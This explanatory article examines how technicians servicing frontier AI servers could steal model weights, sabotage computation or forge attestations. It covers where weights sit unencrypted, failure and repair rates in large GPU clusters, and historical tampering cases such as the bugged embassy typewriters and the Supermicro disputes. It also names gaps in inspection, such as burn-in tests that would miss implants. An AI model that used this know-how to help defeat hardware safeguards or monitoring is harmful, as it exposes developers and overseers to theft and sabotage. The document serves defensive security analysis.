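# Physical maintenance access and the integrity of frontier AI hardware

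## What can someone who services an AI server reach?

Physical maintenance access is the ability to open, repair, replace or update computing equipment as part of its upkeep. It matters in artificial intelligence because companies train and run frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, on servers in large data centres that people have to maintain. A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the investment behind frontier weights at hundreds of millions of dollars.

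A technician who slides a server out of its rack is therefore close to something very expensive, to the circuits that compute the model's answers, and to the components that report which software the machine has loaded. Security engineers say that hardware, firmware and data have integrity when they are unaltered and are what their owner believes them to be. How much a technician could copy or alter depends on the machine's layout, where encryption begins and ends, and the maintenance task.

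### Inside the rack

An AI server has the same basic parts as any other server, plus accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). Each accelerator has its own fast memory. In a conventional design, all these parts sit in one box. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of accelerators, says its DGX B200 server has eight GPUs with a total of 1,440 gigabytes of memory, two Intel host processors, two operating system drives and eight self-encrypting data drives.

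Newer designs spread one very large computer across a whole rack. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware* guide, the GB200 rack has 18 compute trays and nine switch trays. Each compute tray is a flat drawer holding four GPUs and two host processors, and the switch trays carry traffic between the GPUs. The 2026 model, Vera Rubin NVL72, has the same total of 72 GPUs and 36 host processors. NVIDIA lists 288 gigabytes of memory per GPU, or 20.7 terabytes for the rack. In a post on the design, NVIDIA says the rack has 1.3 million components and weighs about 4,000 pounds, so a full visual inspection would be hard.

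The host processors run the operating system and feed data to the accelerators. They have their own memory, which weights normally pass through on the way from storage. Network cards link each tray to the rest of the cluster. A GB200 tray has four cards for traffic between servers and two, with their own processors, for storage and management. Each tray also holds a boot drive and four larger drives for cached data.

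Someone servicing the server can also reach the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board that lets staff manage the server remotely even when it is switched off. A GB200 compute tray has its own BMC port and two more for its complex network cards. The switch trays also have BMCs, and NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* shows a BMC port even on the power shelf. Together, these make about seventy management interfaces in one rack, most of them on a separate network from the one that carries the AI work.

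Power shelves convert the building's supply to roughly 50 volts and feed it to the trays through a metal bar. Liquid running through cold plates cools the processors. Neither system handles data, but both matter for security. An attacker can use power draw as a side channel, inferring secrets from how it changes during computation, and IAPS lists cables, cooling and power equipment among the things an attacker might tamper with.

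The size of the weights limits how much of a model someone could take from any one part. RAND, the American research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that frontier models already took terabytes of storage. At 288 gigabytes per GPU, a two-terabyte model needs at least seven GPUs, and so at least two trays. However, the four cache drives in one GB200 tray have a combined capacity of about 15 terabytes, enough for the whole model if the operator keeps a copy there.

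Nearly all of these parts run firmware, which is software that is stored in the part and starts and controls it below the level of the operating system. A single GPU has several pieces of firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how NVIDIA's H100 GPU starts up, because NVIDIA leaves much of the process undocumented. A small Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks the signatures on the code for the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip and establishes encryption keys with the host. Another small processor, SEC2, appears to set up the GPU's protected memory and produce the GPU's signed report about itself.

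Two protections restrict the firmware a component will run. Secure boot allows only firmware with a valid signature, and rollback protection blocks versions below a minimum number stored in secure memory. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe both and caution that secure boot does not fully withstand physical attack.

### Where the weights lie unencrypted

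Encryption has long been routine for data at rest on a drive or in transit over a network. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) acknowledges that data in use by a processor remained exposed until recently. On an ordinary AI server, the weights are therefore decrypted after they leave the drive and are readable in the host's memory, on the connection to the GPU, and in the GPU's memory.

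Confidential computing reduces this exposure by running the work inside a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware shields from the machine's own operator. The host processor encrypts each protected virtual machine's memory with a separate key and decrypts the data only inside the chip. A GPU cannot read this memory directly, so software encrypts the data for transfer and places it in ordinary shared memory, called a "bounce buffer". The GPU fetches the data from there and decrypts it inside its own protected area. Newer processors and GPUs can encrypt the connection between them instead, without using a bounce buffer. VentureBeat reports that one of the latest racks, Vera Rubin NVL72, goes further and encrypts every bus across its GPUs, its host processors and the links between GPUs.

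A GPU can only compute on readable numbers, so code and data must be unencrypted in its memory while it works, as Gu and colleagues note. With confidential computing on, the weights are unencrypted inside the chips' sealed packages and, ideally, nowhere else.

Whether that keeps a technician out depends on what the technician does. The threat model that Gu and colleagues set out for NVIDIA's system includes an adversary who performs ordinary service actions, and the design has to withstand them. The adversary can use the BMC, load different firmware onto the GPU, unplug and reconnect it, or remove it altogether. The model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside, which the researchers consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) regards that exclusion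 as a gap.

An operator also has to turn confidential computing on. In mid-2024, RAND judged that it was not yet ready for production. The H100 platform that Gu and colleagues tested did not yet support it across several GPUs working together, which a frontier model needs. Vera Rubin does support this, according to NVIDIA's documents, but they don't show whether any AI company has turned it on.

### What each kind of job touches

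Servicing covers several jobs with quite different kinds of contact.

| Job | What the worker handles | What enters or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Part replacement | A drive, card, power unit or whole tray, and the connectors around it | A new part arrives with its own firmware; the old one leaves service |
| Firmware update | Stored code in the BMC, host, accelerator, network card or drive, often with no hands on the machine | New code arrives and stays |
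| Diagnosis | Logs, management ports and test software, sometimes on a running machine | Test tools arrive; logs and captured data may leave |
| Return to the manufacturer | The whole unit, outside the owner's custody | The unit leaves; a repaired unit or a substitute comes back |
| Disposal | Drives, boards and chips at the end of their life | Everything leaves for good |

What a technician can reach depends heavily on whether the power is on. Host and accelerator memory lose their contents soon after the power goes, so a GPU on its way to a repair shop should carry no weights in its main memory. Drives keep their data without power, as do the small memory chips that store firmware and settings. Diagnosing a running machine therefore gives the closest access to the weights in use. Hardware returned to the manufacturer spends the longest time out of the owner's sight, but it holds the least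 to steal if the operator has removed or wiped the drives. Disposal can leak stored data, but it gives no chance to tamper with a machine the owner will use again.

New rack designs are changing maintenance work. NVIDIA says that Vera Rubin's compute trays, which have no internal cables, hoses or fans, can be assembled in about five minutes, compared with nearly two hours for the previous design. Staff can replace a switch tray while the rack keeps running, and the GPUs run health checks continuously without interrupting their work. Fewer people will probably need to open trays in the data hall, and more of the detailed repair will probably move to a workshop. That removes some opportunities for tampering on site but creates others in transit and in the workshop. Replacing a switch tray in a running rack also means connecting new hardware to a system that may be holding model weights.

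### Theft, altered computation and false evidence

Tampering can do three kinds of damage, and they call for different defences.

To steal weights, an attacker has to reach readable weights, or encrypted weights together with the key, and then get terabytes of data out past any monitoring. IAPS points out that nobody can memorise a file of that size, which makes weights easier to defend than ideas. A technician has an advantage over a remote thief because they can carry a drive out of the building. The theft also has to succeed only once, since no later repair can bring the copy back.

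An attacker can sabotage a model without taking anything out of the building, by changing hardware or firmware so that the model trains badly, gives wrong answers or fails at a chosen time. Encryption gives little protection against a fault inside the chip that does the arithmetic. In *Security*, a talk to AI researchers and policymakers, Thiergart (2025) argued that rivals' incentive to sabotage each other's systems would grow steeply once AI did much of the research on its successors, and that gradual, covert sabotage could waste a developer's resources for a long time before anyone noticed.

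False evidence here means false reports from a machine about itself. Modern hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the software it loaded, which a remote party may rely on. Petrie and Aarne want to build on this so that AI developers can prove claims about their use of computing power to a regulator or a foreign government without revealing trade secrets. Someone who extracted a signing key, or replaced the part that takes the measurements for the attestation, could make such claims falsely.

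The likely culprit also changes when a developer (the prover) makes claims to an outside inspector (the verifier). The owner of the hardware is the victim in theft and sabotage, but here the owner may have a reason to cheat, and also decides who opens the machine. Rules that protect an owner from a dishonest technician therefore don't help an inspector who distrusts the owner. An inspector can tolerate a few compromised devices, though, while an owner guarding weights cannot. Petrie and Aarne argue that verification only requires that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected, because a claim about thousands of accelerators does not depend on any one of them.

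### How servicing differs from manufacturing and hacking

IAPS reserves the term "hardware supply chain attack" for tampering before installation. Someone in a factory can alter many units at once, but usually does not know which will end up holding a valuable model. Someone who services a machine knows which one it is and where it is, and works on it after it has passed its acceptance tests. However, each visit covers only a few machines and normally leaves a record. A remote intruder can make repeated attempts from another country, but has to get through the network defences and cannot add or remove parts.

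Maintenance risks overlap with supply-chain and network risks. An honest technician can install a spare part that somebody altered months earlier. Staff also deliver many firmware updates over the management network, so an intruder who takes over that network may be able to do part of a technician's job remotely.

Service workers are hard to place in existing lists of threats for the same reason. RAND catalogued 38 ways to steal model weights and sorted them into nine categories. One category is "unauthorized physical access", but a technician with a work order is authorised. Vendors with access to information are listed under supply chain attacks, and bribery and "organizationally approved access" are listed under human intelligence. A bribed repair engineer from an outside contractor belongs in all three categories.

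### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most later work on AI security takes its vocabulary from the same RAND study. The study defines five classes of attacker by their resources, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the attacker definitions unchanged.

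| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access |
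| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people across several professions, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and had them rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method of theft was for each class of attacker. It then assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1. The study covered only theft, so its levels have little direct bearing on integrity problems such as altered computation or false evidence. The 2026 draft SL5 standard also covers integrity and availability.

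A dishonest technician acting alone resembles the insider in OC3, although RAND's definition refers to insiders within the organisation, which doesn't quite fit a contractor's engineer. A technician paid by an intelligence service becomes part of an OC4 or OC5 operation. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated hardware supply chain attacks as much harder than software ones for the two weakest classes of attacker, because hardware attacks require physical access, a relationship with a manufacturer or a sustained presence. Service work routinely provides physical access, so an attacker with modest resources and the right job can matter more than their budget suggests.

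Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some well behind. This was his informal impression and may be out of date. If he was right, most developers had not yet reached SL3, the first level that covers insider threats. RAND thought in 2024 that SL5 was not yet attainable and that reaching it would require help from the national security community. Its experts largely agreed about digital attacks but differed widely over physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, the three categories that a corrupt repair visit falls into.

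## How often is AI hardware serviced, and by whom?

The more often machines need repair, the more opportunities a dishonest technician has. In a large AI cluster, some machines need repair every day. Training spreads one job over thousands of accelerators that work in step, so a single failed part can halt all the others. Operators therefore count failures carefully, and several have published their counts, but they have published much less about who does the repairs.

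### Failure rates in large clusters

The best-known figures come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times in that period. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for work such as firmware upgrades, and the other 419 were unexpected. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected stops, and faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 72. Meta's table gives the share for faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but this is probably a misprint, because 148 out of 419 is 35.3% and the table's percentages add up to only about 95, while its counts add up to 419.

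Taking the two largest hardware causes together gives a yearly fault rate per GPU:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.091

That is about nine faults a year for every 100 GPUs. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have about 9,100 faults a year, or 25 a day. Counting all 419 unexpected stops raises the figure to 47 a day, about one every half hour. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a similar estimate for 100,000 GPUs. Its own data come from a much smaller cluster, which had 17 failures on 504 GPUs in 55 days.

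Meta has since published figures for a larger job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server holds eight GPUs, that rate would mean about 29 interruptions a day on 100,000 GPUs. But the paper also gives a figure of one failure every 18 minutes for training on 100,000 GPUs, which is 80 a day. Failures may therefore grow faster than the number of machines.

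Two other operators' figures are lower. IBM had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose daily failure rate fell from 2% to 0.1% once engineers had dealt with recurring faults.

| Source | What it counts | Per day at 100,000 accelerators |
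|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | GPU and GPU memory faults | 25 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | All unexpected interruptions | 47 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Interruptions on 32,000 GPUs | 29* |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Failures at 100,000 GPUs | 80 |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | Failures on 504 GPUs | 61 |
| *ReviveMoE*, citing IBM | Hardware failures | 8–21* |
| *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* | Failures after early faults were fixed | 13* |

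*Assumes that the rate is per server and that each server has eight GPUs.

The tenfold spread arises partly because operators count different events, and some interruptions are caused by software. The age of the hardware also matters. At its initial failure rate of 2% a day, the BlueLM cluster would have had 250 failures a day if scaled up in the same way, so a new cluster probably gets far more repair visits than one that has been running for a while.

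The mix of faults also varies. Memory caused 155 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's newer job, more than any other cause. Yet *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of two and a half years of errors on the Delta supercomputer, found that GPU memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware, and that the GPU System Processor was the most vulnerable component.

Few failure rates for rack-scale systems are public. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, the industry analysts Patel and Nishball (2025) wrote that the copper backplane linking the GPUs in a GB200 rack was still unreliable after extensive testing, and that the tools for tracing its faults were poor. They expected rapid improvement, and their account is now more than a year old. A fault in a shared backplane can involve any of the rack's 72 GPUs, so a technician may have to open several trays to trace it.

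Google has published repair counts for newer accelerators, but not rates. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system trained on about 264,000 repair histories from six types of machine, including 18,481 for NVIDIA's B200 and 43,987 for Google's own TPU v7x. Nobody outside Google can calculate a failure rate from these counts without the number of machines and the period covered, but they show that repair is routine and happens on a large scale.

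### From faults to visits

Many faults don't require anyone to visit the machine. Meta's engineers cleared most of the operating system crashes in the 32,000-GPU job by rebooting the server, and software bugs caused 48 of the interruptions. Many stops are deliberate. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 9,582 manual interruptions, most of which engineers made to change the code or test new settings.

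*AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), which presents a simulator of cluster failures, says that operators usually try automated tests and repairs first, and a person takes over only if those fail. Its example settings, chosen for illustration, are 30 minutes for an automated repair and three days for a manual one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar progression at an AI developer with thousands of GPUs, from a software reboot to a power cycle to handing the machine to the vendor.

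Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days of Llama 3 training, but there may have been more than three repairs. Automation can keep a job going by removing a broken server and restarting on a spare, and someone may still have to fix the broken server later.

Wen and colleagues describe how Google handles a machine that may be faulty. Monitoring software takes the machine offline, and stress tests run on it for many hours. If it fails, the diagnostic system identifies which of more than 100 replaceable parts is likely at fault and gives a technician repair instructions. For a suspect processor, the technician first reseats it (takes it out and puts it back), then replaces it, then replaces the motherboard. The tests run again after each attempt, and if the machine keeps failing, expert technicians take over the diagnosis. One fault can therefore lead to several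 visits by different people.

Network faults also require visits. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between accelerators, cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in which each network link lasts five years on average. The first link failure would stop a job within half an hour, and the same assumption implies about 55 link failures a day. Someone has to go to the rack to replace a cable or an optical module, but often doesn't need to open a server.

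The number of servers opened each day is harder to estimate because operators rarely publish the share of faults that lead to hands-on work. If between a quarter and all of the 25 daily GPU and memory faults do, technicians would open between six and 25 servers a day in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, or roughly 2,300 to 9,100 a year. With eight GPUs per server, they would open the average server every 16 months at the higher rate and every five and a half years at the lower rate. Faulty drives and network cards, repeat repair attempts and early-life failures would add to these totals.

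Some machines would need more visits than others. Pattabiraman and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a small proportion of servers cause most of the recurring failures. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes one machine whose GPUs dropped out three times in ten months. The BlueLM developers found that machines with past failures were more likely to fail again even after repair, and kept them out of large training runs. Retiring such machines reduces repeat access but also sends more hardware to disposal.

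Failure prediction could lead technicians to service machines that still work. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) proposes software that would flag at-risk GPUs early enough for staff to inspect or replace them before a failure interrupts a job.

Technicians open servers thousands of times a year, so an opening alone is not a warning sign. A security team has to compare what the technician did with what the work order called for, and the records may contain mistakes. Wen and colleagues mention occasional misrecorded actions in Google's data.

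Most of these visits give poor access to weights in use, because the operator has already taken the machine out of service. The greater concern is that the machine could return with an implant. In the Beam developers' clusters, every repaired machine must pass a test of two to two and a half hours that stresses its GPUs, processor and connections. Such a test is meant to find unreliable hardware, so a machine with an implant that did not affect performance could pass it.

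Firmware updates reach far more machines than repairs do. During Llama 3 training, Meta's automated maintenance, which included firmware and operating system upgrades, interrupted the job about once a day. Updates like these can be installed without a visit, so counting visits understates how often someone has a chance to change a machine.

### Who does the repairs

The operator's staff, or contractors under its direction, handle much of the routine work. At large companies such as Google and Meta, on-site technicians reseat parts, change cables and replace failed components. Google once let engineers and technicians choose the repair, but software now makes most of those choices. Wen and colleagues report that automated diagnosis covers 93.9% of cases on H100 machines and 82.8% on a newer TPU. Technicians who follow the software's instructions have less say over which machine they open and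 which part they touch. The experts who take over unsolved cases have more freedom and probably spend longer with each machine.

Manufacturers' engineers take over when the operator can't fix a fault or when a warranty requires it. Many of IBM's hardware failures needed vendor repair. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on a new type of accelerator, found that repair times depended mainly on when outside servicing of the accelerators could take place. Operators probably depend most on outside engineers for new hardware, which fails most often and which their own staff know least well.

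Some of the people who service an AI developer's hardware may work for other companies. A developer can rent a cluster from a cloud provider, or put its own servers in a colocation centre, a building whose owner rents out space, power and cooling. Colocation companies commonly offer "remote hands", meaning that their staff do simple jobs on a customer's equipment when asked. Manufacturers often send a local subcontractor instead of their own engineer. The developer may therefore have no contract with the person who opens a server holding its model weights.

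Very little is public about how any of these employers vet their workers. The general information security standard ISO 27001 calls for background screening, but outsiders can learn little from a certificate about how thorough the checks are or whether they cover a subcontractor's replacement worker. When IAPS published its study, there was no security standard specifically for AI data centres. The study also called for urgent improvement on weaknesses for which several vendors and providers share responsibility, a description that fits repair work. Outsiders can estimate how often servers are opened, but they cannot estimate how many people open them because there is no public data on the number of people with service access, their employers or their turnover.

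### Robots and parts left in place

An operator could use robots to reduce the number of visits. Meta is testing robots at two sites, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians*, which draws on reporting by WIRED. In Altoona, Iowa, two dual-armed robots have worked on cabling since June 2025, and Meta is also evaluating a robotic arm that switches servers off and on. At the Prometheus site in Ohio, other machines reseat components.

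The effect on human access is still small. The robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision, and tbreak adds that they struggle with cables on the floor and need people to open doors for them. A Meta worker thought a successful cable-swapping robot could remove up to 80% of the work in some roles, but this is one person's guess, and the robot doesn't exist yet. Robots already in regular use do simpler jobs. Techstrong IT mentions moving racks and tracking inventory, and Fortune (2026) reports strong demand for four-legged robots that patrol and film data centres.

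The other approach is to leave failed parts in place. *FailSafe* (2025) presents software that keeps a model running efficiently on an irregular number of GPUs, such as seven when the eighth has failed. Salpekar and colleagues divide a training job into groups that can fail separately, so the rest of the job continues while one group restarts. Both methods make repairs less urgent, so an operator could save them up for a few well-supervised sessions.

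How long an operator can wait between repairs depends on how much hardware each fault disables. At 25 permanent faults a day, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with 10% spare capacity would use up its spares in about 400 days if each fault disabled one GPU, or in 50 days if each disabled a whole eight-GPU server. The spares would actually last longer, since a reboot clears some faults. *Story of Two GPUs* estimated that large systems would need 5–20% extra capacity just to absorb GPU failures, so a long gap between repairs would mean buying even more hardware.

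Robots also need maintenance, which gives a new group of people access to the data hall. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes an extreme case, a data centre in space that humans would visit only as a last resort. Its proposed design includes robots that repair one another, spare robots, and a visiting spacecraft that can replace them all. With four robots that each work 95% of the time, at least two would be available 99.95% of the time. This figure is optimistic, according to the study, because a failure in shared software or power could disable several robots at once.

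A technician can open only one server at a time, but anyone who controls the update system for a fleet of maintenance robots may be able to alter the behaviour of all of them. The robot maker's engineers and remote support staff would need as much scrutiny as the technicians the robots replace. Robot makers may not be ready for that. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) states that hardware security in robotics "has received very limited attention", and describes how researchers gained full control of leading industrial robots by making minor changes to the hardware. However, a robot could improve security by recording every movement it makes at a rack, provided that the people who maintain it cannot edit the recording.

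## What do known cases of physical tampering show?

Cases of tampering at embassies, banks and government offices show what people have done with physical access to equipment, how long the tampering went unnoticed and how it was discovered. The evidence ranges from an official history and guilty pleas to press stories that the companies involved deny.

| Case | Evidence | Who had access | Time unnoticed | How it came to light |
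|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bugs in US embassy typewriters | Official history | Probably Soviet intelligence, while customs held the machines | Up to almost eight years | An ally's warning, then an X-ray search |
| Parts swapped in US border agency computers | Criminal charges | A supervisor on the night shift | Not published | Hidden cameras |
| Device inside a bank's network | Investigators' account | Someone who could reach a network switch | Not published | Unusual traffic from a server |
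| Network equipment intercepted in transit | Leaked documents | NSA staff | Months in one case | The leak |
| Insider's part in the Stuxnet attack | Press reports | An engineer at the plant | About three years | The malware spread outside the plant |
| Spy chips on Supermicro boards | Disputed press reports | Allegedly, Chinese agents | Disputed | Disputed |

### Bugs in embassy typewriters

The best-documented case is the Soviet bugging of typewriters in American diplomatic buildings. Maneki (2012), in the US National Security Agency (NSA) history *Learning from the Enemy*, counts sixteen bugged machines, thirteen in the Moscow embassy and three in the Leningrad consulate. The bugs picked up what a typist wrote and sent it by radio to a nearby listening post. Soviet intelligence most likely installed them while customs held the typewriters in transit, and investigators found no sign that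 any American had helped. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install a bug in half an hour.

The Soviets shipped the first bugged typewriter to Moscow in October 1976 and the last in January 1984, improving the design through five generations. The NSA first found a bug in July 1984. By then, some of the typewriters had been sending out embassy documents for six months and others for more than seven years.

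Routine inspections had missed all of the Soviet bugs in the US embassy in Moscow. In 1983, an ally, which Crypto Museum names as France, found a Soviet bug in its own embassy equipment. The NSA responded with Project GUNMAN, replacing about ten tons of equipment in the Moscow embassy and shipping the old machines home for examination. About 25 people worked on the search, comparing X-rays of each item with known standards. The technician who found the first bug said he had been lucky, because after so many X-rays he could easily have missed it.

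An American technician checked embassy typewriters in 1978. Going by the shipping dates, the Soviets had already sent four bugged machines to Moscow by then. He found nothing because he X-rayed only the parts where he expected a change. Many of the NSA's specialists later made a similar mistake by expecting to find a bug in encryption equipment, when the Soviets had bugged typewriters, which handled text before it was encrypted. Inspectors of AI servers could make the same mistake if they concentrated on the security chips, since the weights are readable in other parts of the machine.

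Poor records then made it impossible to assess the damage. The embassy had no central inventory, and its equipment diagrams often did not match what the supplier had delivered. The State Department also routinely destroyed records every two years. As a result, the FBI could not establish where the bugged typewriters had stood or who had used them. An AI developer that discovered an implant would need to know which models had run on the machine since the implant was installed, and could only find out from repair and workload records going back that far.

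### Thefts by people with a job to do

Recent criminal cases come closer to ordinary maintenance, although the motive was money. The Department of Justice describes a scheme that ran from October 2017 to September 2021 at a defence contractor in New Hampshire. An employee who received broken military aiming lasers stole parts meant for repairing them, and an accomplice resold stolen items online. The accomplice pleaded guilty and received a prison sentence of a year and a day. The scheme lasted nearly four years, which suggests that nobody reliably checked the parts issued against the devices repaired.

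In September 2026, federal prosecutors charged a Customs and Border Protection supervisor in Maine with stealing components from government computers. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Customs supervisor busted for stealing Core i7 CPUs*, the supervisor allegedly removed processors, memory and drives from at least 46 machines, replaced them with inferior parts and traded in the originals for store credit. The estimated damage was $105,800, or about $2,300 per machine. Tom's Hardware places the computers at three border facilities, but Weidmayer (2026), in *US border agent charged with stealing computer parts at Maine office*, places all 46 at one.

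These are still allegations, but if they are true, one employee altered dozens of government computers despite a written order not to move any parts. Hidden cameras recorded the supervisor opening machines during the midnight shift, but presumably someone was already suspicious before the cameras were installed. The swaps were also fairly crude, since a simple inventory of each computer's parts would have revealed them. A spy would try to make the altered computers pass that check.

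### A device in a bank

Physical access can also let an attacker set up remote access. The security company Group-IB investigated a break-in, made public in 2025, in which criminals connected a small computer to the same network switch as a bank's cash machine. The device let them reach the bank's internal network remotely, bypassing its firewall. Group-IB does not identify the person who planted the device or say how long it was there.

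Investigators noticed that one of the bank's monitoring servers was making connections at regular intervals, but standard tools could not show which program was responsible. They found the malicious program only after examining the server's memory. By then the attackers had spread further, and they kept their access through a mail server even after the bank removed the device. They aimed to withdraw cash fraudulently, but the bank and its investigators stopped them in time.

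This account comes from a security vendor, so it carries less weight than a court judgment, but it is detailed and fits a wider pattern. Infosecurity Magazine's *UNC2891 Money Mule Network Reveals Full Scope of ATM Fraud Operation* links the same group to three attacks on two Indonesian banks between 2022 and 2024. Schneier's *Banks Attacked through Malicious Hardware Connected to the Local Network* (2018) describes an earlier series of attacks that used cheap, widely available devices. Criminals without a state's resources can therefore carry out this kind of tampering. Removing a suspicious device from a data centre is not enough, because the attacker may no longer need it.

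### Interception and Stuxnet

Intelligence agencies can tamper with equipment before its owner receives it. In *No Place to Hide* (2014), the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA newsletter leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to the newsletter, NSA staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign targets, installed implants, repackaged the equipment and sent it on. One implant first contacted the agency only after several months.

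The public learned of the programme from the leak, not from a customer who had found an implant. The manufacturers may not have been involved. Cisco, whose equipment appeared in a photograph with the newsletter, protested to President Obama. Equipment can therefore be tampered with even when its manufacturer is honest, and spare parts and repaired servers travel by the same kinds of delivery route as new equipment.

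The Stuxnet malware damaged uranium centrifuges in a part of Iran's Natanz plant that had no internet connection. In 2019, the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News that Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into the plant by posing as a mechanic. In 2024, the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* instead identified the insider as a Dutch engineer who worked in Dubai. No government has confirmed either account.

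Both accounts put the insider's work at around 2007. Antivirus researchers identified Stuxnet in 2010, after it had spread to computers outside the plant. Stuxnet is the clearest example of sabotage here. It also produced false evidence, showing the plant's operators normal readings while their centrifuges were failing.

### The Supermicro dispute

The best-known allegation of tampering with server hardware remains unproven. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to motherboards from Supermicro, an American server manufacturer. According to a summary by DCD, a data centre trade publication, the report said that Amazon found such chips while considering buying a company called Elemental and told the FBI, and that Apple then found one too and removed all its Supermicro servers.

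Amazon and Apple both rejected the story. In a statement carried by Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack*, Amazon's cloud division said it had not known of any malicious chips when it acquired Elemental and had not worked with the FBI on the matter. Apple sent a denial to Congress. According to The Register's *Decoding the Chinese Super Micro super spy-chip super-scandal* (2018), Apple said it had dropped Supermicro because it had accidentally installed an infected driver from Supermicro's customer website on a development machine. If so, a supply-chain attack did occur, but through software rather than a malicious chip.

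According to Fortune (2021), security experts also disputed the story's technical details, and a named source disavowed it. The Register (2018) lists the director of the FBI, the US director of national intelligence and the British intelligence agency GCHQ among those who questioned the story, but adds that intelligence services have a long history of misleading statements. Supermicro's best argument, reported in MacRumors' *Supermicro CEO Joins Cook in Calling for Bloomberg to Retract* (2018), was that the allegations implied many affected motherboards, yet Bloomberg had not produced a single one.

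In a 2021 article, Bloomberg claimed that its first story had covered only part of a longer history, in which US officials investigated and monitored repeated Chinese tampering with Supermicro products (quoted in Tsai, 2021, *The Long Hack*). Supermicro (2021) called the new article a "mishmash" of old and inaccurate allegations. It said that the NSA stood by its earlier comments and could not confirm the new claims.

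The typewriter case suggests that the story is technically plausible, but its claims about Amazon and Apple are probably wrong. Both companies made specific denials and had the expertise to examine a suspicious board, and Apple would have taken a serious legal risk by lying to Congress. The claim about secret government investigations is harder to judge, because officials who were watching a foreign operation would have good reason to deny it. An altered motherboard that independent laboratories could examine would be much better evidence than another anonymous account.

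### AI servers that went to the wrong place

The criminal cases involving Supermicro since then have been about exports. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) traces the main case to an indictment that a federal court in New York unsealed on 19 March 2026. The indictment names three people, whom Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) identifies as a senior vice president who sat on its board, a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor. The company is not a defendant.

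A Super Micro contractor pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, over a scheme to divert AI servers (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Constantin puts the scheme's value at $2.5 billion (*Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The company's board member and co-founder denies the charges.

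The Stack reports that, according to prosecutors, the defendants sent the real servers to China and set out thousands of non-working "dummy" servers for inspectors. An inspector who counted boxes and checked labels could have concluded that nothing was missing. Running a calculation on a random sample of the servers would have exposed the replicas, but it would not necessarily reveal an implant in a working server.

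Two other cases from 2026 suggest that the problem extends beyond one group. In August, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly forging documents to hide exports of AI servers to China. They include a senior NVIDIA manager, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). In October, US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling servers allegedly worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

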